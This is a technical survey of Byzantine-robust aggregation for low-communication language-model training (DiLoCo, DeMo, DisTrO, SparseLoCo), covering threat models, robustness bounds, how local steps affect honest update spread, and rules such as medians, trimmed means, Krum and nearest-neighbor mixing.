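# Robust aggregation of pseudo-gradients in low-communication training (DiLoCo, DeMo, DisTrO, SparseLoCo)

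## How low-communication training works and what a malicious peer can send

Low-communication training lets many computers train one neural network together over ordinary internet links. Each computer, or peer, holds a full copy of the model. In some methods, each peer trains alone for many steps before sending an update. In others, it sends a heavily compressed update at every step, and some methods combine many local steps with compression. The peers then combine their updates, normally by averaging, and continue from the common result. DiLoCo, DeMo, DisTrO and SparseLoCo are the best-known methods of this kind. In their basic form, all four accept whatever the peers send without checking it.

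That trust is reasonable when one company owns all the machines, but much less so when strangers contribute them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with peers who could join and leave freely. Earlier runs over the internet, such as the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, admitted only approved participants. Older research on robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority of peers cannot steer, but most of it concerns gradients that peers send at every step. It is a separate question whether medians, clipping and filtering still work on updates that have built up over tens or hundreds of steps, and whether infrequent exchange hides a malicious peer's influence or exposes it.

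### From data-parallel training to DiLoCo

The standard way to train on many machines is data-parallel training. Every machine holds the same parameters and computes the gradient of the loss on its own slice of the data. The machines average their gradients and all take the same optimizer step, so their parameters stay identical. The result matches what a single machine would get from one large batch.

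Each GPU has to send a message about as large as the model at every step. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) reports traffic of 2,416.6 megabytes per GPU per step for a model of 1.18 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would need more than five minutes to send that, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days at 60 megabits per second. The run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so training would last about 5,000 years.

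*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) borrows its approach from federated learning, which trains models across devices without moving their data. Peers exchange updates only once every H steps. Below, θ denotes the shared parameters, n the number of peers, α the outer learning rate and μ the outer momentum. One round goes as follows.

1. Each peer i copies the shared model: θᵢ ← θ.
2. It takes H inner steps alone, on its own share of the data. The optimizer is AdamW, which scales each parameter's step using running averages of that parameter's recent gradients and of their squares.
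3. It subtracts where it ended from where it began: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient.
4. The peers average their pseudo-gradients: Δ̄ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n.
5. The outer step updates the shared model with Nesterov momentum: m ← μm + Δ̄, and then θ ← θ − α(Δ̄ + μm).

The vector m starts at zero and holds a decaying sum of past averages, so the shared model keeps moving in directions that successive rounds share. The order of subtraction in step 3 gives the pseudo-gradient the same sign as a gradient, so the model moves towards the peers' models when the optimizer subtracts it. With α = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step just averages the peers' models. With H = 1 and ordinary gradient descent as the inner optimizer, DiLoCo is the same as data-parallel training.

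Each peer keeps its own AdamW running averages from one round to the next. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing them too, which tripled the traffic and brought no significant gain. Keeping the averages local matters for security because the other peers then receive only the pseudo-gradient, which contains no record of the 500 steps that supposedly produced it.

The published value of H is 500. The main experiment used eight peers, a 150-million-parameter model, an inner learning rate of 0.0004, α = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. It started from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps and ran for 128 rounds. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 on held-out text (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). Data-parallel training on the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. A single machine that made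 eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

Later work has mostly confirmed this. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) repeated the experiment from scratch with a slightly different architecture and got 13.73, against 13.68 for data-parallel training. They also trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four groups of machines in Canada, Finland and two US states, over links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. Each group trained independently for about 67.5 minutes, then spent about 300 seconds exchanging updates. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models of up to 10 billion parameters, mostly with H = 30. With eight peers, the loss was 3.9% worse than data-parallel training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% worse at 2.4 billion. With two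 peers, DiLoCo's loss at 2.4 billion parameters was slightly lower than that of data-parallel training.

In DiLoCo, peers exchange messages rarely, but each message is as large as the model. The other three methods shrink the message. DeMo exchanges at every step, but each peer sends only the largest frequency components of its local momentum, then subtracts them from that momentum. *Democratizing AI*, from Nous Research, uses the name DisTrO for a family of optimizers that builds on DeMo and can send just the sign of each selected component. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) introduced SparseLoCo in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. It keeps DiLoCo's H inner steps but sends only the largest entries of each block, using two bits for each, and stores the remainder locally for later rounds.

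### What a Byzantine peer may do

The word "Byzantine" comes from research on fault tolerance in distributed computing. A Byzantine peer may send anything, whether because of a hardware fault, a software bug, corrupted data or an attacker. Researchers treat these causes alike because a defense that survives the worst message also survives an accidental one.

A peer that goes silent is a much easier problem than one that sends false data. When Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped each peer's update half of the time, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, even with different kinds of text on different peers. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets training continue while whole groups of machines fail. But tolerating failures doesn't protect a system from false reports. The Google design weights each group's update by the number of tokens it reports, multiplied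 by its tokens per step, so a group that doubled its reported tokens without changing its reported steps would get four times the weight. This is harmless among a single company's data centers, but untrusted peers could exploit it.

The usual threat model assumes that up to b of the n peers are Byzantine and that nobody knows which. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lets them collude, know the combining rule and see the honest peers' vectors before choosing their own. Recent papers keep these assumptions. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), for example, the Byzantine peers observe every message between the server and the honest peers throughout training. These assumptions are fairly realistic for open networks. Peers in the Covenant-72B run upload their updates to storage whose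 location every participant can see, so a peer that uploads late could probably read some of the others' updates first.

The attacker may try to stop training by driving the loss up or keeping it from falling. The attacker may instead try to bias training so that the run finishes normally but produces a model the attacker prefers, which is harder to notice.

In this model, Byzantine peers cannot alter what honest peers send, and in the basic version they cannot interfere with the computation that combines the updates. They must also be a minority. If b is half of n, the honest and malicious halves can send equally coherent sets of updates, and no rule can identify the honest set from the updates alone.

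The minority condition has to hold in every round among the peers that contribute to that round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that a server which picks a few peers at random will eventually pick too many malicious ones. In the extreme case of one peer per round, the chance of picking an honest peer every time is (1 − b/n) raised to the number of rounds. With a tenth of the peers malicious and DiLoCo's 128 rounds, that chance is about one in 700,000. In an open network, one operator may also register many peers, so b is a guess about who controls the accounts.

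### One peer can move an average anywhere

Take a single parameter and three peers. The two honest peers send 0.9 and 1.1, so their mean is 1.0. The third peer would like the average to be −5, and sends −17:

(0.9 + 1.1 − 17) / 3 = −5

A peer can make the average of n updates equal any vector it chooses by sending n times that vector minus the sum of the other updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so reweighting the peers does not help unless the malicious peer's weight is zero, which requires knowing whom to exclude. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates cannot set the average exactly, but can still wreck the run by sending values large enough to dominate the average.

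Data-parallel training without local steps fails in the same way, but each message matters more in DiLoCo. An honest pseudo-gradient in the published setup summarizes 500 steps on about 260 million tokens, and a malicious peer can produce a vector of the same shape without training at all. The outer step applies the average to the shared model, and outer momentum carries part of it into later rounds. The usual safeguards inside training do not prevent this. Charles and colleagues clip the inner gradients for stability but leave the outer ones unclipped. Inner clipping happens on the peer's own machine, so it affects only peers that run the prescribed code.

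A value of −17 is easy to spot next to 0.9 and 1.1, and taking the median is enough to stop this attack. The median of the three numbers is 0.9, which is very close to the honest mean, and it would still be 0.9 if the attacker sent minus a million. Attacks are harder to stop when the attacker sends something that an honest peer might have sent.

### The standard criterion, and why honest spread decides everything

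Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave the definition of robustness that most of the field now uses. Let F be the combining rule and x₁, …, xₙ the vectors it receives. Take any group S of n − b of them, and write x̄ for the mean of that group. The rule is robust with coefficient κ if, for all possible inputs and every such group,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the peers i in S).

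The left side is the rule's squared error if S is the honest group. The right side is κ times the honest spread, which is the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. The inequality has to hold for every S because we don't know which group is honest. For three numbers and b = 1, the median satisfies it with κ = 1. In the example, the honest spread and the median's squared error are both 0.01. The average has a squared error of 36, and no finite κ satisfies the inequality for the average because the attacker can make that error as large as it likes.

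Allouah and colleagues show that no rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b), where n is the number of peers and b is the maximum number that are malicious. For example, suppose that up to two of eight peers are malicious, and that six peers send 0 and two send 1. If the two peers sending 1 are the attackers, the honest peers agree exactly, so their spread is zero and the rule must return 0. If the attackers are instead two of the peers sending 0, the honest mean is 1/3 and the honest spread is 2/9. The rule must still return 0, because its inputs are identical in both cases, and its squared error is then 1/9. The ratio of error to spread is 1/2, which matches the formula for n = 8 and b = 2. With three malicious peers out of eight the bound rises to 1.5, and with four it is undefined.

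Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, call this the currently accepted notion of robustness. They define the smallest valid κ for each rule and find that several guarantees previously considered tight are loose. A published κ is therefore an upper bound on the damage, and the actual damage may be smaller.

Once the rule is fixed, so is κ, and the only other quantity on the right side is the honest spread. A combining rule has only the n vectors and the distances between them, not the true update, so it can reject a vector only for lying further out than honest vectors do. If honest peers all sent nearly the same update, any deviation would stand out and a malicious minority could achieve almost nothing. The more honest peers differ, whether because they read different text or because training took them along different paths, the further a malicious update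 can be from the true one and still pass for an honest update.

The damage the allowance permits depends on its size relative to the honest update. If the two honest numbers are instead 0 and 2, their mean is still 1, but an attacker who sends −17 makes the median 0, and the parameter does not move. With −0.5 and 2.5, the mean is again 1 but the median is −0.5, so the parameter moves the wrong way. An attack that was almost harmless now reverses the update because the honest numbers have a wider spread, even though the rule and κ are the same.

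The effect persists however long training runs. For plain gradient descent with a robust rule, Allouah and colleagues bound the squared length of the honest peers' gradient at the model that training returns, which would be zero at a perfect stopping point. Their bound is 4κG², where G² is a ceiling on the honest gradients' spread, plus a term inversely proportional to the number of steps. More training shrinks only the second term. A matching result shows that no algorithm, however it combines the updates, can guarantee an error below the order of (b/n)G².

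Applying this criterion to DiLoCo requires caution because it sums error over all parameters, and a language model has billions of them. Suppose honest peers typically differ from their mean by 0.01 in each of a million entries. Their total squared spread is then 100, so a rule with κ = 1 can be wrong by 10 in one entry, a thousand times the normal variation there, and still satisfy the criterion. Rules that treat each parameter separately prevent this kind of error, but the κ guarantee alone does not.

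The definition holds for any vectors, including pseudo-gradients, and Allouah and colleagues (2024) apply it to updates that peers accumulate over many local steps. However, their convergence proof assumes that peers run plain stochastic gradient descent and that there is no outer momentum. DiLoCo uses AdamW for the inner steps and Nesterov momentum for the outer step, and Charles and colleagues note that its averaged pseudo-gradient is in general not the gradient of any function. So the bound on a single round's error still holds for DiLoCo, but the convergence guarantee does not automatically follow. The single-round bound also loosens as the honest pseudo-gradients spread out. Both their spread and the length of their mean grow over H inner steps, and how much a malicious peer can do depends on which grows faster.

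## What many local steps do to the spread of honest updates

A pseudo-gradient is the sum of H inner steps. Components that point the same way at every step grow in proportion to H, while random variation partly cancels and grows only like the square root of H. Long rounds should therefore reduce the spread of honest updates relative to their size, unless the peers' data differ or their models drift apart.

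### A simple model of one round

Suppose the peers use plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with inner learning rate η, and that at step t peer i computes the gradient

gᵢₜ = m + dᵢ + εᵢₜ.

Here m is the signal common to all honest peers. The vector dᵢ is a lasting difference that comes from peer i's data, and εᵢₜ is noise from the batch that the peer happened to draw at that step. Across honest peers the dᵢ average to zero and have mean squared length ζ². The noise has mean squared length σ² and is independent between steps and between peers. If m and dᵢ stay constant during the round, the pseudo-gradient is

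Δᵢ = η(Hm + Hdᵢ + εᵢ₁ + … + εᵢH).

The signal has length ηH‖m‖ and the data difference has a typical length of ηHζ. For independent noise the squared lengths add up, which gives a total of Hσ² and a typical length of η√H·σ. The honest spread, divided by the squared length of the signal, is then approximately

(σ²/H + ζ²) / ‖m‖².

The inner learning rate cancels out of the ratio of an honest update's typical distance from the mean to the size of the signal. If all peers draw from the same data, ζ is zero and this ratio falls as 1/√H, so going from one local step to 500 cuts it by a factor of about 22. If their data differ, the ratio never falls below ζ/‖m‖.

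If σ² = 100, ζ² = 1 and the signal has length 1, a typical honest peer lies about 10 signal lengths from the honest mean at H = 1, 2.1 at H = 30 and 1.1 at H = 500. Noise and data differences contribute equally at H = 100, and further steps reduce the distance only a little. The signal also shrinks as training approaches a minimum, but σ and ζ need not, so the relative spread can rise late in training at any H.

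### Client drift and curvature

The assumption of a constant gradient becomes less accurate as rounds get longer, because each peer reaches different parameters and the gradient there is different. This effect is called client drift, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, define as the deviation of local updates from the true global gradient direction and attribute to differences in data. Identical data do not prevent it entirely. Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, point out that local models still move apart between exchanges because each peer draws its own batches.

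How far they move apart depends on the shape of the loss. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, worked this out for identically distributed data. They approximate the gradient as linear around the peers' average. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, each step multiplies the existing gap between a peer and the average by (1 − ηλ) and then adds fresh noise. After H steps the variance of the gap is proportional to

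1 + (1 − ηλ)² + (1 − ηλ)⁴ + … + (1 − ηλ)^(2(H−1)).

In a flat direction, λ is zero and the sum is H, which gives the square-root growth of the simple model. In a steeper direction with ηλ = 0.01, the sum levels off near 50, so at H = 500 the variance is a tenth of that in the flat direction. The signal levels off too, because the peer has nearly reached the minimum along that direction. By H = 500 it has moved about 99 times as far as in its first step, compared with 500 times in the flat direction. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves 14-fold over the round, compared with 22-fold in the flat direction, and more steps would hardly improve the ratio in the steeper direction. Where the loss curves downwards, signal and gaps both grow faster than in the simple model, and their ratio again levels off.

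The strength of the noise also varies by direction. Dimlioglu and colleagues cite evidence that its variance grows roughly as the curvature λ raised to a power between 1 and 2, which would make honest peers disagree most along high-curvature directions. They tested this with four peers and five local steps on three small models (a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer). The directions in which peers disagreed covered a substantial part of the gradient's component along the highest-curvature directions. Honest disagreement therefore leaves a malicious update the most room in the directions where a given displacement raises the loss fastest.

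### A guarantee that improves with H

Allouah and colleagues proved in 2024 that long rounds can remain advantageous under attack. They analyze a version of FedAvg, the standard method of federated learning, in which peers run plain SGD for H steps and a server combines the results with a rule that satisfies the κ criterion instead of averaging them. They assume that gradient noise is at most σ², that differences between the honest peers' gradients are at most ζ², and that each peer's gradient changes by at most L times the change in the parameters.

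Their theorem bounds the squared gradient length averaged over T rounds. Apart from a term for noise and the random selection of peers, the bound contains:

- an optimization term, 5D₀ / (THηα), where D₀ is the initial excess loss and α the outer learning rate;
- drift from noise, (10/3)η²L²(H − 1)σ²;
- drift from data differences, (40/3)η²L²H(H − 1)ζ²;
- error due to Byzantine peers, 165κ(σ²/H + 6ζ²).

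The Byzantine error is of order κ(σ²/H + ζ²), which has the same form as the simple model's relative spread. With σ² = 100 and ζ² = 1, the bracket is 101 at H = 1, about 4.3 at H = 30 and 1.2 at H = 500, an 84-fold improvement overall. The exact theorem gives data differences (ζ²) six times as much weight, so its bracket falls from 106 to 9.3 and then 6.2, a 17-fold improvement.

The constants are also too large for the bound to predict the damage in an actual run. With two malicious peers out of eight, the best possible κ is 0.5, and the Byzantine term at H = 500 is about 510 even with ζ² = 1. The theorem does establish how the worst case scales.

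The proof follows the simple model closely. Allouah and colleagues first show that, after H steps, the honest models' mean squared distance from their own mean is at most η²(3Hσ² + 18H²ζ²). Multiplying this bound by κ gives the largest squared error the robust rule can add in that round. They then compare this error with the progress the honest peers make in H steps, which amounts to dividing by η²H². The noise part becomes proportional to σ²/H, and the part from data differences stops depending on H.

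This works only if drift stays limited, so the theorem requires an inner rate η of at most 1/(16LH) and a product ηα of at most 1/(36LH). At the highest permitted inner rate, the two drift terms total at most 0.013σ²/H + 0.052ζ², which is 0.055 in the running example at H = 500. Allouah and colleagues also give a schedule that lowers the inner rate as the planned number of rounds grows. With this schedule, the drift error goes to zero in the limit, but the Byzantine error does not. If η stayed fixed as H grew, drift from noise would grow like H and drift from data differences like H², until H exceeded 1/(16Lη) and the theorem no longer applied.

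The step-size condition caps the product ηH, so 500 small steps take a peer about as far as one step at the highest rate allowed for H = 1. The round then resembles a single step on a batch 500 times as large. The optimization term is at least 180LD₀/T whatever H is, so the theorem does not guarantee that longer rounds will reduce the number of rounds needed. DiLoCo takes 500 times fewer rounds for the same number of inner steps, whereas in the theorem the extra computation per round improves robustness.

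Peers can also make that trade without local steps. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) studies training with one gradient per exchange and proves that plain robust SGD cannot avoid an error of order κσ². The noise error disappears in the limit if each peer sends a running average of its gradients (local momentum). In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026), the statistical error of a regression problem falls in inverse proportion to the number of fresh samples each peer uses per round. In all three analyses, the benefit comes from averaging more data into each message.

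Neither local steps nor momentum removes the error caused by lasting differences between workers' data. Ruan and colleagues' bound also covers differences that grow with the gradient. The error is of order κζ²/(1 − κB²), where ζ² is the fixed part of the differences and B² scales the part proportional to the squared gradient. This error increases sharply as κB² approaches 1. A defense can do better only with information that the updates do not contain. Xiao and colleagues give the server a small vetted dataset. The server uses this dataset to compute a reference direction, then pulls each update towards it.

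### Why an earlier bound grew with H

Data and Diggavi had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They too studied SGD with H local steps and different data at each peer, using an inner rate of 1/(8LH), which is also of order 1/H. Their server filters out outlying updates, and they assume that fewer than a quarter of the selected peers are malicious. The error that remains after long training grows in proportion to H, and part of it is present even without attackers. For batches of one example, that part is 11Hσ² + 36Hζ². With σ² = 100 and ζ² = 1, it is 1,136 at H = 1 and 568,000 at H = 500.

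Both results are upper bounds, so they do not contradict each other, but the older one is much looser. The first reason is that Data and Diggavi allow the summed noise of H gradients to have a variance of H²σ², which would be right if the noise pointed the same way at every step. Allouah and colleagues use the fact that the noise in each new batch has zero mean, whatever happened earlier in the round. The products of noise from different steps therefore average to zero, and the variance of the sum grows only in proportion to H.

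The older proof also measures the filter's error against too little progress. It divides the squared error of a whole round by H, while the newer proof divides by H², the rate at which the squared length of the honest update grows. For data differences, this changes the ratio from H²/H, which grows with H, to H²/H², which does not. For noise, the two improvements together change the ratio from H²/H to H/H², which shrinks as H grows.

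The older bound also suits language models poorly because the noise part of its filtering error includes a factor of 1 + 4d/(3n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of peers selected. For DiLoCo's 150-million-parameter model and eight peers, that factor is about 25 million.

### Tests with 5 to 35 local steps

Allouah and colleagues tested their prediction on two image tasks, each with 150 peers. The first used FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with data that differed between peers. The second used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, divided uniformly among the peers. In each round, the server selected 26 peers for FEMNIST or 29 for CIFAR-10, mixed each update with its nearest neighbors, and combined the results with a trimmed mean. Thirty peers were malicious in the FEMNIST test. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports 15 malicious peers in the main text and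 30 in the appendix.

The experiments used between 5 and 35 local steps (H), an inner learning rate of 1/H and four published attacks. Over this range, σ²/H falls by a factor of seven. More local steps gave higher accuracy against the stronger attacks on both datasets, as the theorem predicts.

However, this evidence is weaker for DiLoCo than it looks. The number of rounds appears to have been the same for every H, in which case peers with H = 35 processed seven times as much data as peers with H = 5. If so, the comparison shows that longer rounds help when they add computation, but not whether they help when total computation is fixed. The networks were also small, with roughly 2.4 million parameters for FEMNIST and 1.3 million for CIFAR-10. The longest rounds were about as long as the 30-step rounds in most of Charles and colleagues' DiLoCo experiments, and far shorter than H = 500.

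### Does the theorem cover DiLoCo?

A limit on η derived for plain SGD does not directly apply to DiLoCo, because DiLoCo's inner optimizer, AdamW, rescales the steps. Recent theory has not closed this gap. For example, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) analyzes a DiLoCo-type method without attackers, but its proof replaces AdamW with SGD and writes the pseudo-gradient as a plain sum of H gradients.

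The basic averaging argument may still hold with AdamW. If AdamW divided every peer's gradient by the same numbers, the ratio of signal to noise would not change. But each peer keeps its own running averages from round to round, so two peers may scale the same gradient differently. With the settings that Charles and colleagues used, the averages cover about the last 10 steps for the gradient and the last 100 for its square. A round of 500 steps mostly overwrites the averages from the previous round, but a round of 30 steps still carries much of the earlier scaling, which adds a source of spread that the theorem omits.

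DiLoCo also does not follow the step-size condition. When Charles and colleagues varied H from 1 to 300, they kept the inner rate that had worked best at H = 30 and retuned only the outer rate. Their inner rate rises during the first 1,000 steps and then decays to 5% of its peak by the end of the run, on a schedule that does not depend on H. Scaling the inner rate as 1/H would have made it 300 times smaller at H = 300 than at H = 1.

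The condition may be stricter than real problems need. *Local Steps Speed Up Local GD for Heterogeneous Distributed Logistic Regression* (2025) gives a loss bound for two peers with different data that, after an initial period, improves as the product ηH grows. The long local movement that Allouah and colleagues rule out therefore improves this bound. But the result covers a simple classifier trained with exact gradients and no attackers, so it is only tentative evidence that the condition could be relaxed for DiLoCo.

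Data differences are probably the smallest of these concerns. Language-model training usually gives peers random shares of the same corpus, and Charles and colleagues split every batch evenly among them. The peers' gradients at a common model are then nearly the same on average, so ζ² is close to zero and the spread comes from noise and the drift it causes. In this case, the simple model predicts the greatest benefit from a large H. That benefit would disappear in an open network where honest peers picked their own text.

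Theory for training without attackers supports the same division between noise and data. *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (Patel, Stich and colleagues, 2026) compares convergence rates for SGD with local steps on convex problems. In its bounds for peers whose gradients differ by a limited amount, the noise terms shrink as H grows, while the term for data differences does not change. The paper also shows that drift depends only on how much the peers' gradients disagree along the path of the average model, not on the largest disagreement anywhere. If the same held under attack, the ζ² in Allouah and colleagues' theorem would overstate the problem.

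### What measurements of DiLoCo show

Drift has a measurable cost in DiLoCo, but a small one. Charles and colleagues trained models with different numbers of peers at H = 30 and recorded the following losses on held-out text:

| Parameters | Data-parallel | 1 peer | 2 peers | 4 peers | 8 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
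| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |

The one-peer column is the baseline, because a single peer takes the same outer steps but has no other peers' updates to differ from its own. Going from one peer to eight raises the loss by 4.0% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. In a formula fitted to all the runs, the loss rises by about 0.8% with each doubling of the number of peers. No run in the fit had more than eight peers, so applying the formula to a network of dozens would be a guess.

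Synchronizing at every step gave the worst results, but from H = 5 to H = 300 local steps between synchronizations, the loss rose with H, and it rose less in larger models. The best outer learning rate also increased with H. This surprised Charles and colleagues, since more divergence between peers would seem to call for smaller outer steps. It makes sense if the averaged update becomes less noisy as H grows.

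*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) also found little degradation at H = 100. This DiLoCo variant exchanges a few layers at a time instead of the whole model at once. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.66, against 2.67 for data-parallel training. After 250 billion tokens, both reached 2.45.

These results show that the honest average is good, but not that individual honest updates are close to it, because averaging cancels much of the peers' disagreement before it can affect the loss. A robust rule, however, has to work with the individual updates.

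A more direct measure is the cosine similarity between two peers' pseudo-gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Streaming DiLoCo* reports values between about 0.1 and −0.1, with lower values for larger models. In the simple model, a similarity of c means the honest spread is (1 − c)/c times the squared length of the common signal, or nine times at c = 0.1. With two malicious peers out of eight and the best possible κ of 0.5, the robustness criterion then allows a squared error 4.5 times the squared length of the signal, so the error could be about twice as long as the signal. The criterion would guarantee an error shorter than the signal only if the similarity exceeded one third.

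If noise alone explained a similarity of 0.1, making rounds 4.5 times as long would reach that threshold. Values of zero and below suggest that this would not be enough. Independent noise around a common signal cannot produce a negative average similarity at any H, so the model is wrong to assume that peers' updates simply accumulate a shared direction over a real round. For DiLoCo, the encouraging evidence about long rounds therefore comes from the quality of the average, while the one direct measurement of agreement between peers suggests that their updates are spread widely enough to leave an attacker plenty of room.

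## Medians, trimmed means and distance filters

A robust aggregation rule takes the n pseudo-gradients of a round and returns one vector of the same size, which the outer step uses in place of the average. Some rules sort the values of each parameter separately, while others measure distances between whole updates. Five updates with two entries each, including one from a malicious peer E, show how the rules work.

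| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −17 |
| Second entry | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −17 |

The honest mean is (3, 3) and the honest spread is 6. The average of all five updates is (−1, −1), so E alone has reversed the step. The squared error of the average is 32.

### Sorting each parameter separately

The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values of each parameter and keeps the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if n is even. The first entries sort to −17, 0, 3, 4, 5 and the second entries to −17, 1, 2, 4, 5, so the median is (3, 2), with a squared error of 1. No peer sent this vector, since the 3 comes from B and the 2 from A.

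The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2b. With b = 1, it averages 0, 3 and 4 for the first entry and 1, 2 and 4 for the second, giving (2.33, 2.33) with a squared error of 0.89. Unlike the median, this rule needs a value for b in advance.

A lemma in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) explains why trimming works. A malicious value larger than every honest value is among the b largest, so trimming removes it. Trimming likewise removes any malicious value smaller than every honest value. Any malicious value that survives therefore lies between the smallest and largest honest values.

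The attacker can still do damage, because trimming also removes honest values from the opposite end. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing these rules, gives an example with three honest updates, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and an attacker that sends the negative of their mean. For the first entry, the rule discards the attacker's −4 and the honest 7, then averages 1 and 4. It returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) instead of the honest mean, (4, 5, 6).

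The lemma also bounds this error. If the peers' data do not differ, the error in one parameter is at most

(h/(n − 2b)) × V + (3b/(n − 2b)) × U,

where h is the number of honest peers, V is the distance of the honest mean from the true value and U is the largest deviation of any honest peer. With two malicious peers out of 20, the bound is 1.125V + 0.375U. With two out of eight it is 1.5V + 1.5U, which is larger than the deviation of the most extreme honest peer.

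### Comparing whole updates

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n updates. Every update pulls on it equally hard at any distance, whereas distant updates pull harder on the average, which minimizes the total squared distance. The geometric median has no closed formula, so programs approximate it in steps. The algorithm in *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) starts at the average, weights each update by one over its distance from the current point, moves to the weighted average, and repeats until the point hardly moves. In the example, it converges to about (2.59, 2.38), with a squared error of 0.56.

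Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the submitted updates unchanged. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbors, and picks the lowest. With five peers and b = 1, each score has two terms:

| Peer | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 18 | 35 |
| B | 5, 17 | 22 |
| C | 10, 17 | 27 |
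| D | 5, 10 | 15 |
| E | 650, 765 | 1,415 |

Krum returns D's update, (5, 4). It excludes the attacker by a wide margin but also discards the updates from A, B and C, so its squared error is 5, the largest among the four robust rules here. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

Nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM), from the 2023 paper by Allouah and colleagues, replaces each update with the average of that update and its n − b − 1 nearest neighbors before another rule is applied. In the example, each mixture contains four updates. The honest peers are one another's nearest neighbors, so all four of their mixtures are (3, 3). E's mixture, which includes A, B and C, is (−2.5, −2.25). The median of the five mixtures is (3, 3), exactly the honest mean, and Krum returns the same point. The match is rarely exact in general, because a malicious update that lies near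 the honest ones gets into their mixtures.

Bucketing, an older method, averages random groups of updates before passing the averages to the aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues object that it reduces the spread of the honest updates only on average over the random groupings, and that an unlucky grouping can make the rule much less robust.

### Cost and guarantees

The next table compares the rules for n updates with d entries each, where r = b/(n − 2b). The κ formulas come from Allouah and colleagues' comparison and omit constant factors, so they show how each rule's guarantee changes with b and n, but not its actual error.

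| Rule | Work per round | Malicious peers tolerated | κ, without constants | 2 of 8 malicious | 2 of 20 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | d × n log n | b < n/2 | (1 + r)² | 2.25 | 1.27 |
| Trimmed mean | d × n log n | b < n/2 | r(1 + r) | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Geometric median | d × n per repetition | b < n/2 | (1 + r)² | 2.25 | 1.27 |
| Krum | d × n² | 2b + 3 ≤ n | 1 + r | 1.50 | 1.13 |
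| NNM, then any of these | d × n², plus the rule | b < n/2 | of order b/n | – | – |
| Lower bound for any rule | – | b < n/2 | r | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The trimmed mean's κ approaches zero as attackers become fewer, because a rule that trims nothing is the average. In these formulas, κ never falls below 1 for either median or for Krum, so these rules may miss the honest mean by about the honest spread even if only one peer in a thousand is malicious. NNM removes this weakness by shrinking the spread before the rule is applied. Experiments broadly agree with the theory. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that learning under attack is consistently better with the trimmed mean than with either median.

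Krum's computation grows with n², but DiLoCo needs it only once per round. With eight peers and a 150-million-parameter model, computing the 28 pairwise distances takes roughly 13 billion arithmetic operations, compared with some 2 × 10¹⁷ for one peer's 500 inner steps. Moving the data is a larger burden, because peers can compute an average by passing partial sums along, whereas all these rules need the n separate values of each parameter or the distances between separate updates.

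### Failures without an attacker

The κ guarantee allows a rule to miss the honest mean even when every peer is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed that this error can stop training from reaching the optimum. The paper calls the median, the geometric median and Krum "middle-seekers" because they look for the middle of the updates, which differs from the mean whenever the noise is lopsided or clustered.

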